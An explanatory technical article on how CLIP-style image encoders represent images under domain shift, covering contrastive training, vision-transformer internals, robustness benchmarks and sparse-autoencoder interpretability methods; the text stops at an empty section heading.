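# How CLIP-style image encoders represent images under domain shift

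## What is a CLIP image encoder, and what counts as a domain shift for it?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. OpenAI introduced it in 2021. The name also refers to OpenAI's own models, and other groups have trained many encoders the same way. A CLIP-style image encoder is the image network from such a pair. It takes an image's pixels as input and outputs an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers.

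A domain is a group of images that share a style or source, such as photographs, sketches or satellite images. Domain shift is a change of domain between the images used to train a model and the images it later handles, while the object classes stay the same. A classifier trained to recognize lions in photographs tends to do badly on drawings of lions. CLIP-style encoders usually do much better, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks want to know what in the encoder makes the difference. Studying this requires knowing how the encoder turns an image into an embedding and what a "shifted" image has shifted from, and the second is not obvious.

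### Training on images and captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the public internet, as Radford, Kim and colleagues describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). To cover as many visual concepts as they could, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query. Most of the queries were common words and article titles from the English Wikipedia.

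They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word. This was difficult because people write many different things alongside a picture, and the network learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. They then chose an easier task. Given a batch of pictures and their captions, the two encoders only had to produce vectors that could be used to match each picture to its caption. This was four times more efficient than the simpler network.

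For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, the image encoder $f_v$ computes a vector for each image $x_i$ and the text encoder $f_t$ computes a vector for each caption $t_j$. The cosine similarities between the image and caption vectors form an $N \times N$ table, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training raises the similarities on the diagonal and lowers the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had over a billion entries, of which 32,768 were true pairs.

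The loss is the one that Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write out in full. With $s_{ij} = \cos\left[f_v(x_i), f_t(t_j)\right] / \tau$, it comes to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when image $i$ matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions, and the right-hand term is small when caption $i$ matches its own image better than it matches the other images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a wrong match that scores almost as high as the right one. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with everything else, though Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, if an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a wrong one, the odds in favour of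 the right caption are $e^{5}$, or about 148 to 1.

This loss is not defined in terms of objects or classes, so encoding any feature that helps distinguish one image-text pair from another lowers it. Style is one such feature. The caption "charcoal sketch of a lion" fits a drawing but not a photograph, so embeddings that record both the charcoal and the lion give a lower loss than embeddings that record only the lion.

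### From captions to a classifier

Once training is over, the text encoder can turn a list of class names into an image classifier. Someone puts each name into a template, such as "a photo of a lion", and the text encoder computes a vector for each of the $K$ resulting sentences. Scaled to length one and stacked as rows, these vectors form a matrix $W$, and the scores for an image $x$ are

$$\text{scores}(x) = W\,\frac{f_v(x)}{\lVert f_v(x)\rVert}$$

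The model predicts the class with the highest score. The temperature multiplies all the scores equally, so it doesn't change the prediction. This is an ordinary linear classifier, except that its weights come from text instead of labelled images. The procedure is called zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term more broadly than usual. It usually refers to classes a model has never seen, but they apply it to datasets the model hasn't trained on. The training set may well have included many captioned images of lions.

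The wording of the text prompts affects CLIP's accuracy, partly because a class name on its own can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes, has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird. Putting class names into the template "a photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5. With these changes, the best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. ResNet-50 had been trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, while the CLIP classifier used none of them. The same CLIP model was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue slides and counting objects.

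### One image through a vision transformer

Radford and colleagues trained eight image encoders, three of which are vision transformers. The one discussed most often below is ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "base" size and 16 is the side length of a patch in pixels. The following example traces a picture of a lion through this encoder.

The image is first shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Each of the 196 patches is a block of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder then adds a second learned vector, different for each place in the grid, to record where the patch came from. The result is called a token. Besides these 196 tokens, the encoder uses one more, the class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. It collects information about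 the image as a whole.

The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. Every layer has an attention step and a small feed-forward network (MLP), and each of them adds its output to the vectors already there:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. It has 12 heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over all 197 tokens, uses them to average 64-number summaries of those tokens, and adds a transformed version of the average to the token's vector. For example, a head might carry information from the patches around the mane to the class token. The MLP processes each token separately.

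Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a token's vector, so the vector at any depth is its starting value plus the sum of all the outputs so far. This running total is called the residual stream. It makes the encoder easier to analyze, because one can work out how much a particular head contributed to the final sum.

After the twelfth layer, the encoder keeps only the class token. It normalises this vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix that reduces its 768 numbers to 512, giving the embedding, which lies in the space shared with text. The patch tokens affect the embedding only through the information that attention has moved from them to the class token. An activation is the vector at any chosen layer and token. Counting only the vectors that come out of each layer, one image of a lion gives 12 × 197 = 2,364 activations and a single embedding. A claim about how "CLIP represents"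 something therefore needs to specify either the embedding or a particular layer and token, because what holds for a patch token in layer 4 may not hold for the embedding.

The other five encoders of 2021 are enlarged or modified versions of ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small learned filters across the image, layer after layer, and has no class token. Radford and colleagues replaced ResNet's final averaging step with a single attention step that pools the grid of features into one vector. Findings about embeddings can hold for both designs, which Crabbé and colleagues compare in one study, but findings about class tokens or about particular heads in the middle layers apply only to transformers. The transformers used computing power about three times as efficiently as the ResNets.

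### The usual test sets

Most of what anyone knows about CLIP under domain shift comes from a handful of image collections, nearly all built around ImageNet's class list.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could to gather 10,000 new photographs, on which existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes: paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks,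 Zhao and colleagues, 2019), contains 7,500 real photographs in 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home with random viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds. The resulting dataset has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. DomainNet, from *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018), uses its own list of 345 classes rather than ImageNet's. It has about 0.6 million images, with every class represented in six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles, photographs and sketches.

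These datasets are often grouped as "out-of-distribution" sets, but they change different things. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the non-photographic parts of DomainNet change the style. A sketched strawberry lacks the fine texture of a photographed one but may still be easy to recognize. ImageNet-A contains only photographs and changes the difficulty. For its dragonfly class, 81,413 photographs were downloaded, and a ResNet-50 filter removed those it could handle, leaving 8,925. These were cut to a varied shortlist of 1,452, from which 80 were picked by hand. People label the finished dataset with about 90% accuracy, so its images are hard for a particular family of networks, even if the difficulty carries over to others. ObjectNet also contains hard photographs, but their difficulty comes from how the objects lie in the frame, not from selecting images that a classifier got wrong.

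Hendrycks and colleagues also built a companion set, ImageNet-O, from objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For example, it includes a Tyrannosaurus, while ImageNet has a class for triceratops but not for Tyrannosaurus. A model should have low confidence on these images, since no label fits. ImageNet-O is not a domain shift as defined above, because the classes have changed. It is also an awkward test for CLIP, because Hendrycks and colleagues advise using it only on models whose training data stayed within the 1,000 classes. CLIP also has no fixed list of classes, so a user can add "Tyrannosaurus" as a label.

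### What the scores mean

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 dates from 2021, but researchers still use it as a test subject. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, report these zero-shot accuracies for it:

| Test set | Classes | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | (reference) | 68.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | new photographs, same recipe | 61.9% |
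| ImageNet-R | 200 | style | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | style | 48.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | difficulty | 50.0% |

The encoder scores higher on ImageNet-R (77.7%) than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has fewer classes and they are easier to tell apart. The score doesn't show that the encoder recognises paintings and plush toys better than photographs. ImageNet-R has 200 classes instead of 1,000, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose them so that mistakes would be glaring. No image requires telling a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier, for example. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% on all of ImageNet, but 92.1% on ordinary photographs of just these 200 classes. Its accuracy on the renditions is 36.1%, so the change of style lowers its accuracy by 56 points.

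The 77.7% should therefore be compared with the same encoder's accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models this way, restricting their predictions to the 200 classes for both photographs and renditions. Even without that figure for ViT-B/16, we know its accuracy drops by at most 22.3 points on the renditions, because accuracy on the photographs cannot exceed 100%. That is well under half of ResNet-50's drop. CLIP's 50.0% on ImageNet-A is also a score out of 200 classes, so subtracting it from the 68.3% understates the drop. Only the V2 and Sketch scores can be subtracted directly from the 68.3%, which gives drops of 6.4 points on new photographs and 20.0 on sketches.

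Raw drops have another problem, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, the other from 90% to 76%. The model with the better score on shifted images is also the one that lost more. Is it the more robust of the two? Their answer was to ask what score one should have expected. When they plotted many ImageNet-trained classifiers, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, the points fell close to a line. Effective robustness is the height of a model above that line:

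$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy predicted from the baseline models. Taori and colleagues fit it after transforming the accuracies with the logit function, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which keeps the trend straight near 0% and 100%.

For ImageNet-V2 a straight line works nearly as well, and Recht and colleagues give one: expected accuracy equals 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 points. The ViT-B/16 encoder scores 68.3% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 55.6% on V2. It scores 61.9%, so its effective robustness on this shift is about 6.3 points. VGG-19, an ImageNet-trained network that Recht and colleagues tested, also scores 61.9% on V2. But its ImageNet accuracy is 74.2%, for which the line predicts 62.2%, so it has essentially no effective robustness. Six points was a large gap at the time.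 Among the more accurate ImageNet classifiers in the survey by Taori and colleagues, those with the highest effective robustness were only one or two points above their line.

CLIP became famous for robustness through a result that used this measure. In 2021 Radford and colleagues compared their zero-shot models with ImageNet-trained ones on seven shifted test sets, made up of the five ImageNet variants above (counting ObjectNet) and two sets of video frames. Every CLIP model lay well above the line, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy shrank by up to 75%. They did not credit the zero-shot method alone, and suggested that the large and varied training set might be responsible. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) then argued for that explanation at length.

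Effective robustness can mislead when models are trained on different data, because it uses ImageNet as the ordinary test, the one that measures accuracy without a shift. That is fair to a network trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet is itself a slight shift for a CLIP model trained on something else. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on 15 million captioned images from YFCC, a collection of user-uploaded media, and compared them with ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models came out as more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the same comparison favored the ImageNet models when held-out YFCC images were used instead, with no change to the networks or the shifted images.

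### Out of distribution for what?

An image is out of distribution only relative to some collection of images, and work on CLIP's representations involves three such collections. The first is the encoder's pretraining data, the captioned images it was trained on. The second is the task's data, which for most of the test sets above means ImageNet's photographs. A zero-shot classifier has not trained on these, but its score on them is the reference, and the template "a photo of a" is worded for photographs. The third is the data on which researchers fitted their analysis tool. To break activations down into readable concepts, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on activations from images that someone has to choose.

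A pencil sketch of a lion from ImageNet-Sketch is probably inside the pretraining data of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, in the sense that the encoder was trained on similar pictures, because a collection of 400 million varied web images likely includes thousands of captioned drawings of animals. The sketch is outside the task's data, because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", as Hendrycks and colleagues note. If a researcher fitted the sparse autoencoder on activations from ImageNet photographs, which is a common and convenient choice, the sketch is also outside the tool's data.

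The answers depend on which collections are used. Some CLIP models, including several in the study by Crabbé and colleagues, were pretrained only on ImageNet photographs with their original web captions. For those encoders, the same lion is also outside the pretraining data. If the autoencoder is instead fitted on all six domains of DomainNet, its training data includes sketches, regardless of the encoder's pretraining data.

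Confusing the three leads to mistakes. If the encoder classifies the sketched lion correctly but the autoencoder gives a garbled account of the activations, the autoencoder may simply never have been trained to describe drawings. This result alone doesn't show that CLIP handles drawings by an unusual internal route. Similarly, steady accuracy on sketches doesn't prove that the encoder extends what it learned from photographs to a new medium, because drawings may have been common in pretraining. Shi and colleagues raise this doubt about their own experiments, noting that it is unclear whether the "out-of-distribution" test sets are still out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data, or are less so than for a standard classifier.

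Whether an image is inside or outside a training distribution is also a matter of degree, which can be hard to determine for the pretraining data. ImageNet is public, and researchers know what data they used to train their own tools. But OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train the most studied CLIP encoders, so researchers can only guess how many pencil drawings of lions the training set contains. For encoders trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, researchers can check the data directly.

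## Why do interpretability researchers so often study CLIP image encoders?

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's weights and activations to work out how it produces its output. For images, they very often study CLIP encoders, partly because accuracy scores measure CLIP's robustness to domain shift but don't explain it. The other reasons are mostly practical: researchers can use CLIP's text encoder to label directions in its embedding space, anyone can download the weights, the models are fairly small, and many larger AI models use a CLIP encoder to process images.

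### The multimodal neurons of 2021

Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described single neurons in CLIP's image encoders that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation. The paper compared these neurons to a brain cell that neuroscientists had reported in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

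Goh and colleagues worked mainly on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet-type encoder. They used three methods to find out what a neuron responds to. The simplest was to run a large set of images through the encoder and look at the ones that gave the neuron its highest values, which is how Goh and Michael Petrov found the first multimodal neuron. They also used feature visualization, in which an optimizer adjusts the pixels of an image to maximize the neuron's value. Finally, they turned English words into pictures of text and ranked the words by the neuron's response. None of these methods uses the text encoder, so "responding to a word" means responding to an image with the word written in it.

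The first find was neuron 244, the "Spider-Man" neuron. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, to spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

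This looked like an explanation of robustness. If a unit near the end of the network has a high value for a spider in any medium, a classifier that puts weight on that unit will work on drawings as well as photographs. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, which announced the finding, connected it to CLIP's results on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. There was also evidence that such neurons carry a lot of information about object classes. A linear classifier that used an average of only three neurons per class put the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time.

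If pictures and written words activate the same neurons, writing on a picture should change how the classifier labels it. Goh and colleagues found this weakness, which further supports the idea that the neurons are shared. They pasted the word "trash" onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing under 8% of the pixels, and the prediction became "waste container" in 95.4% of cases.

But this work did not measure robustness itself. Goh and colleagues did not compare a neuron's values on photographs and sketches of the same objects across a test set, or switch off multimodal neurons to see whether accuracy on sketches fell. Their most careful case study was of a Donald Trump neuron, for which they labelled about 650 images by hand. Over 90% of the images that pushed the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero had to do with Trump. This shows what a high value means, but not how many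 caricatures of Trump leave the neuron near zero, because those would be lost among the huge number of unrelated images there. Goh and colleagues note that their plots show a neuron's precision but not its recall.

According to Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), Goh said that a majority of CLIP's neurons show signs of multimodality. The paper instead reports that 76% of a sample of 50 neurons were interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), but a neuron can be interpretable without being multimodal. Some of the interpretable neurons respond to art styles, so the encoder kept information about style as well as information that survives a change of style.

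Many concepts in CLIP have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise personal photos taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was encoded in a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. Most later work has looked for directions and has used more interventions. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), for example, reports multimodal neurons inside a language model and shows that changing their values removed concepts from the captions the model wrote. Testing the claim that multimodal neurons make CLIP robust would require a similar intervention.

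### Naming directions in words

CLIP's text encoder helps researchers interpret directions in its image embeddings. They can type in a phrase, get its vector from the text encoder, and compare that vector with a direction. Some researchers also use text to label individual attention heads. An ordinary vision network has no text encoder, so someone has to look at the images that score highest along a direction and guess what it represents.

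*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) applies the idea to whole images. It approximates an image's embedding as a sum of text vectors,

$$f_v(x) \approx \sum_{k} w_k\, c_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0,$$

where $c_k$ is the vector for the $k$-th entry in a vocabulary and most of the weights $w_k$ are zero. The vocabulary holds the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of a LAION dataset. A pencil drawing of a lion might come out as a large amount of "lion" plus smaller amounts of "sketch" and "pencil".

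Using text vectors to describe image vectors assumes that the two are interchangeable, and they aren't quite. In SpLiCE's tests on captioned photographs, cosine similarity was usually clearly positive between two images or between two captions, but closer to zero between an image and a caption. Image and text embeddings occupy separate cones, a separation known as the modality gap. SpLiCE has to correct for this gap before writing images as sums of words. Zero-shot classification doesn't need this correction, because an offset shared by all the text vectors adds the same amount to every class's score and so doesn't change which class scores highest.

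The gap also appears in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild each embedding from a few active units called latents, each with its own direction. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that most latents responded mainly to images or mainly to text. For example, a latent might respond to pictures of baseball but only weakly to captions about it. Many image latents could still be paired with text latents for related content.

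The split may come from the SAE rather than the encoder. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proves, under some technical assumptions, that wherever a split dictionary exists, an unsplit one that aligns images and text better also exists. An ordinary SAE's training objective does not favor the unsplit dictionary.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, gave the SAE such an incentive. They assumed that a concept shared by images and captions should be equally strong in both, on average. With $z_k$ for the value of latent $k$, their "Iso-Energy" condition is

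$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_k^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}\left[z_k^2\right].$$

To push an SAE towards this, they added a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar latent values. They first tried it on artificial data where they knew the right answer. When the shared concepts had exactly the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary SAE matched the true pattern of concept use with an accuracy of only 0.29, against 0.52 for the modified one, so an SAE can split a concept that the two modalities share.

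They then trained both kinds of SAE on embeddings from six encoders: two of OpenAI's, two from the open-source project OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. With the modified SAE, most latents responded to both modalities, and a few very strong single-modality latents accounted for much of the gap. Deleting the single-modality latents nearly closed the gap, and Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that this doesn't harm performance. Their results support this conclusion for five of the encoders, where recall in matching images to captions changed by about 0.02 or less, but not for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, where it changed by 0.125.

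In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that a concept shared by images and text has a single direction. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then paired the latents that tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs. In all four models they tested, including SigLIP 2, even well-matched latents pointed in noticeably different directions. In CLIP, for example, the two baseball latents had a cosine similarity of 0.58. A single latent for both has to use a direction between the two. In their simplified one-concept model, this loses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity. For baseball that would be 21%.

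Their alternative is to keep the two SAEs separate and match up the latents afterwards. On ViT-B/32, searching by latent values alone ranked the right caption first for 16.0% of images with this method, 6.1% with a shared SAE, and 4.7% with a shared SAE plus the Iso-Energy reward. All three figures are too low for practical use, but the comparison is a problem for the Iso-Energy approach, at least on this encoder.

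The two findings can both be true. The information that matches images to captions may lie mostly in a region that both modalities use, while each concept has a somewhat different direction in each modality. Researchers studying domain shift can therefore use a word as a good first guess at what a direction means, but they still have to check it on images. For example, the text vector for "sketch" may not be the direction along which embeddings of sketches differ from those of photographs.

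Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoided the problem by training a new encoder. They changed ordinary CLIP training by widening the embedding to 55,296 numbers, or features, and setting negative values to zero. Training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs produced embeddings with fewer than 1% of the features active. Most features already responded to both images and text after the first 1% of training. The researchers could name many features by checking which of 98,619 vocabulary words activated each one most. The top images for the "dog" feature include realistic photographs, abstract logos and written text, a range much like that of the 2021 neurons.

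The sparse encoder was about as robust as a dense one of the same size:

| Test set | Dense encoder | Sparse encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 67.1% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8% | 71.9% |

Qin and colleagues' sparse model was worse at matching images to captions. It also had 14% more parameters in its image encoder, and they don't know how much of its accuracy comes from those. They have shown that contrastive training can produce shared features, but not whether ordinary encoders contain similar ones, and they say that findings about their sparse models don't transfer directly.

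### Open weights and manageable size

To study how training data affects a representation, researchers need networks that differ in little besides their training data. CLIP is one of the few cases where they can download such networks. OpenAI released the weights of its encoders, and other groups have since trained the same architectures on LAION, YFCC and other collections. Crabbé and colleagues compared encoders of the same design with different pretraining sets. Such comparisons are rarely perfect, because groups also use different batch sizes, training lengths and other settings.

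OpenAI released two of its encoders, including RN50x4, alongside the multimodal-neuron paper so that others could do interpretability research. Later, *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provided software for recording and altering the activations of more than 75 vision and video models, along with over 80 trained SAEs and related tools. These include SAEs for every layer of a base-size CLIP encoder, each with 49,152 latents.

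CLIP image encoders are small enough for researchers to study every layer, which few could do with a frontier language model. A ViT-B/32, for example, uses larger patches than a ViT-B/16, so it produces only 600 layer outputs per image.

CLIP image encoders are small, but their representations can still be hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues found that their SAEs needed around 500 active latents to describe a single patch, which is a lot for a person to read, whereas SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small use between 12 and 74 per token. One of several possible reasons the researchers suggest is that CLIP receives an image as about 50 patches, while a text can fill 1,024 tokens in GPT-2, so each patch may carry more information. Another is that SAE training methods come from language research and may not suit images.

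### Changing what a larger model says

Many AI models that answer questions about images consist of a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The encoder often stays fixed while the other parts are trained. For example, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds 210 such models from 70 encoders and three language models without updating any of the encoders. Findings about a fixed encoder also apply to the larger model, which inherits the encoder's weaknesses on unfamiliar kinds of images.

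Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, showed that changing a CLIP encoder's activations can control the output of a language model connected to it. They worked with LLaVA-1.5-7b, which passes images through OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder to the language model Vicuna. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on token activations from layer 22 of the encoder and inserted it between the encoder and Vicuna. Without changing LLaVA's weights, they could then set one SAE latent to a chosen value for every token of an image, rebuild the activations, and pass them on.

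In one demonstration, researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a latent associated with pencils, the poem took on the attributes of pencils, and at high values it was only about pencils. LLaVA also correctly described a photograph of strawberries and knives on a cutting board. As the researchers lowered the knife latent below zero, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the strawberries.

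Those examples were hand-picked, so Pach and colleagues also ran a broader test. They asked LLaVA to describe the blank image in one word while they raised 1,000 latents, one at a time. They then used CLIP embeddings to measure how similar each answer was to the images that most activate the latent. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of image and class name score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so the gain is about half the difference between those two scores. The result was nearly the same with ten latents and real photographs instead of the blank image.

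This is good evidence that the language model responds to these directions. It is weaker evidence about how the encoder normally represents a pencil, because Pach and colleagues set the latents to values they chose, and a negative value does more than switch a latent off. Strong interventions can also garble the output. When Qin and colleagues steered a model built on their sparse encoder, changing many features strongly at once produced abnormally long, garbled answers, so they changed only one or two. Both groups think this kind of intervention could be useful for safety, because removing an unwanted concept in the encoder, such as "password" in Qin and colleagues' example, keeps it from reaching the language model.

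### The encoders in use today

Developers would no longer normally choose OpenAI's 2021 encoders. SigLIP, from 2023, is a widely used alternative. Its loss classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not, instead of comparing the captions in a batch with one another, so it depends less on the batch size. SigLIP 2 adds two training tasks, self-distillation and masked prediction, which improve the features of individual patches (*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Other recent encoders trained on images and text include Meta CLIP 2, Perception Encoder and OpenVision, all from 2025.

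Interpretability research has been slower to move beyond OpenAI's CLIP encoders. Pach and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and put SigLIP in an appendix. Lee and colleagues measured directions in four families of encoder, but ran their retrieval and steering tests on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. *Where To Look?* (2026), a study of cause and effect inside vision encoders, notes that recent multimodal models widely use SigLIP encoders but leaves them for future work. Dhimoïla and colleagues made a broader comparison of six encoders, but examined only the final embeddings.

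Staying with older models makes new results easier to compare with earlier ones and lets researchers use existing tools. But some methods will need changes before they work on newer encoders. *Modernising the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner* (2026), which describes how to replace CLIP with SigLIP 2, explains that SigLIP 2 has no class token. It pools the patch tokens in a final attention step instead. Analyses that follow the class token from layer to layer through OpenAI's transformers therefore can't be applied directly to SigLIP 2.

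## How are the encoder's activations collected and broken down into concepts?

An activation in ViT-B/16 is a list of 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret individually. To break activations down into readable concepts, researchers choose images, a layer and a token, record a large number of activations, centre them, and fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to them. They then name each of the SAE's latents after looking at the images that activate it most, and test the name by removing the latent. Some of the choices in this process can hide what changes when the images are drawings instead of photographs.

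PatchSAE is a well-documented example of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that breaks CLIP's activations down into concepts. Lim, Choi and colleagues built it to study how CLIP adapts to new tasks (*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025). They started from an SAE that Hugo Fry trained in 2024 on the class token of a larger CLIP encoder, and kept most of Fry's settings.

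### Choosing images, a layer and a token

Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on ImageNet photographs, the usual choice. An SAE tends to learn latents only for properties that vary across its training images. Photographs of hens, trucks and teapots differ in colour, so a latent for yellow reduces the SAE's error. They hardly ever differ in drawing medium, such as pencil or charcoal, so a latent for charcoal would barely reduce the error, even if the encoder represents charcoal clearly.

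The choice of layer matters because the same patch gives different concepts at different depths. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of ViT-B/16 and compared them on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11, the top latents for a patch of the bridge related to the bridge itself. At layers 5 and 8 they related to its triangular shape, and at layer 2 they were hard to interpret. This is only one picture, but it illustrates the risk of studying a single layer. A change of style that alters edges and textures might show up at layer 5 but be gone by layer 11.

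When an SAE is trained on patch tokens, a researcher can overlay a latent's values on the image to see which parts activate it. Latents for the class token or the final embedding can't be mapped this way, and the final embedding also doesn't show which path its information took through the encoder.

PatchSAE is trained on all 197 tokens at the output of layer 11, the second-last layer. The training loss is an average over tokens, so the class token, which becomes the embedding, accounts for only about half a percent of it. When Joseph and colleagues fitted SAEs to every layer of a CLIP encoder, the class token used more of the available latents in deeper layers, while the patch tokens used fewer. They think this is because information moves from the patches to the class token.

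### Recording and centring

Researchers record activations with a hook, a small function that runs whenever the network's computation reaches a chosen point. The hook can copy the vector at that point or replace it, so researchers also use hooks for later interventions. The Prisma toolkit from Joseph and colleagues includes ready-made hooks. Researchers need to state exactly where they recorded. Lim and colleagues recorded the residual stream after the whole of layer 11, but a hook inside the layer would give different vectors. Some software also counts layers from zero, in which case "layer 11" is the twelfth and last.

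Storage limits how many activations researchers can keep. All 197 tokens from a single layer for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 775 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Many researchers therefore keep a random sample of patches, sometimes only two or four per image. This works well for common textures and backgrounds, but the sample may seldom include a small object.

The activations are then centred, usually by subtracting a fixed vector before encoding and adding it back after decoding. Activations from one layer share a large component, and without centring an SAE would waste latents on reconstructing it. PatchSAE starts this vector at the geometric median of the training activations (the point with the smallest total distance to them) and adjusts it during training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao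 and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean activation and also scales every activation to length one, which discards any information in its length.

The vector subtracted in centring comes from ImageNet photographs. If sketches as a group are offset from photographs in activation space, that offset remains in every sketch's activation after centring, and the SAE has to represent it with latents learned on photographs. Subtracting the sketches' own mean instead would remove the offset, but the centred activations would then no longer show that sketches and photographs differed in this way.

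### Fitting the sparse autoencoder

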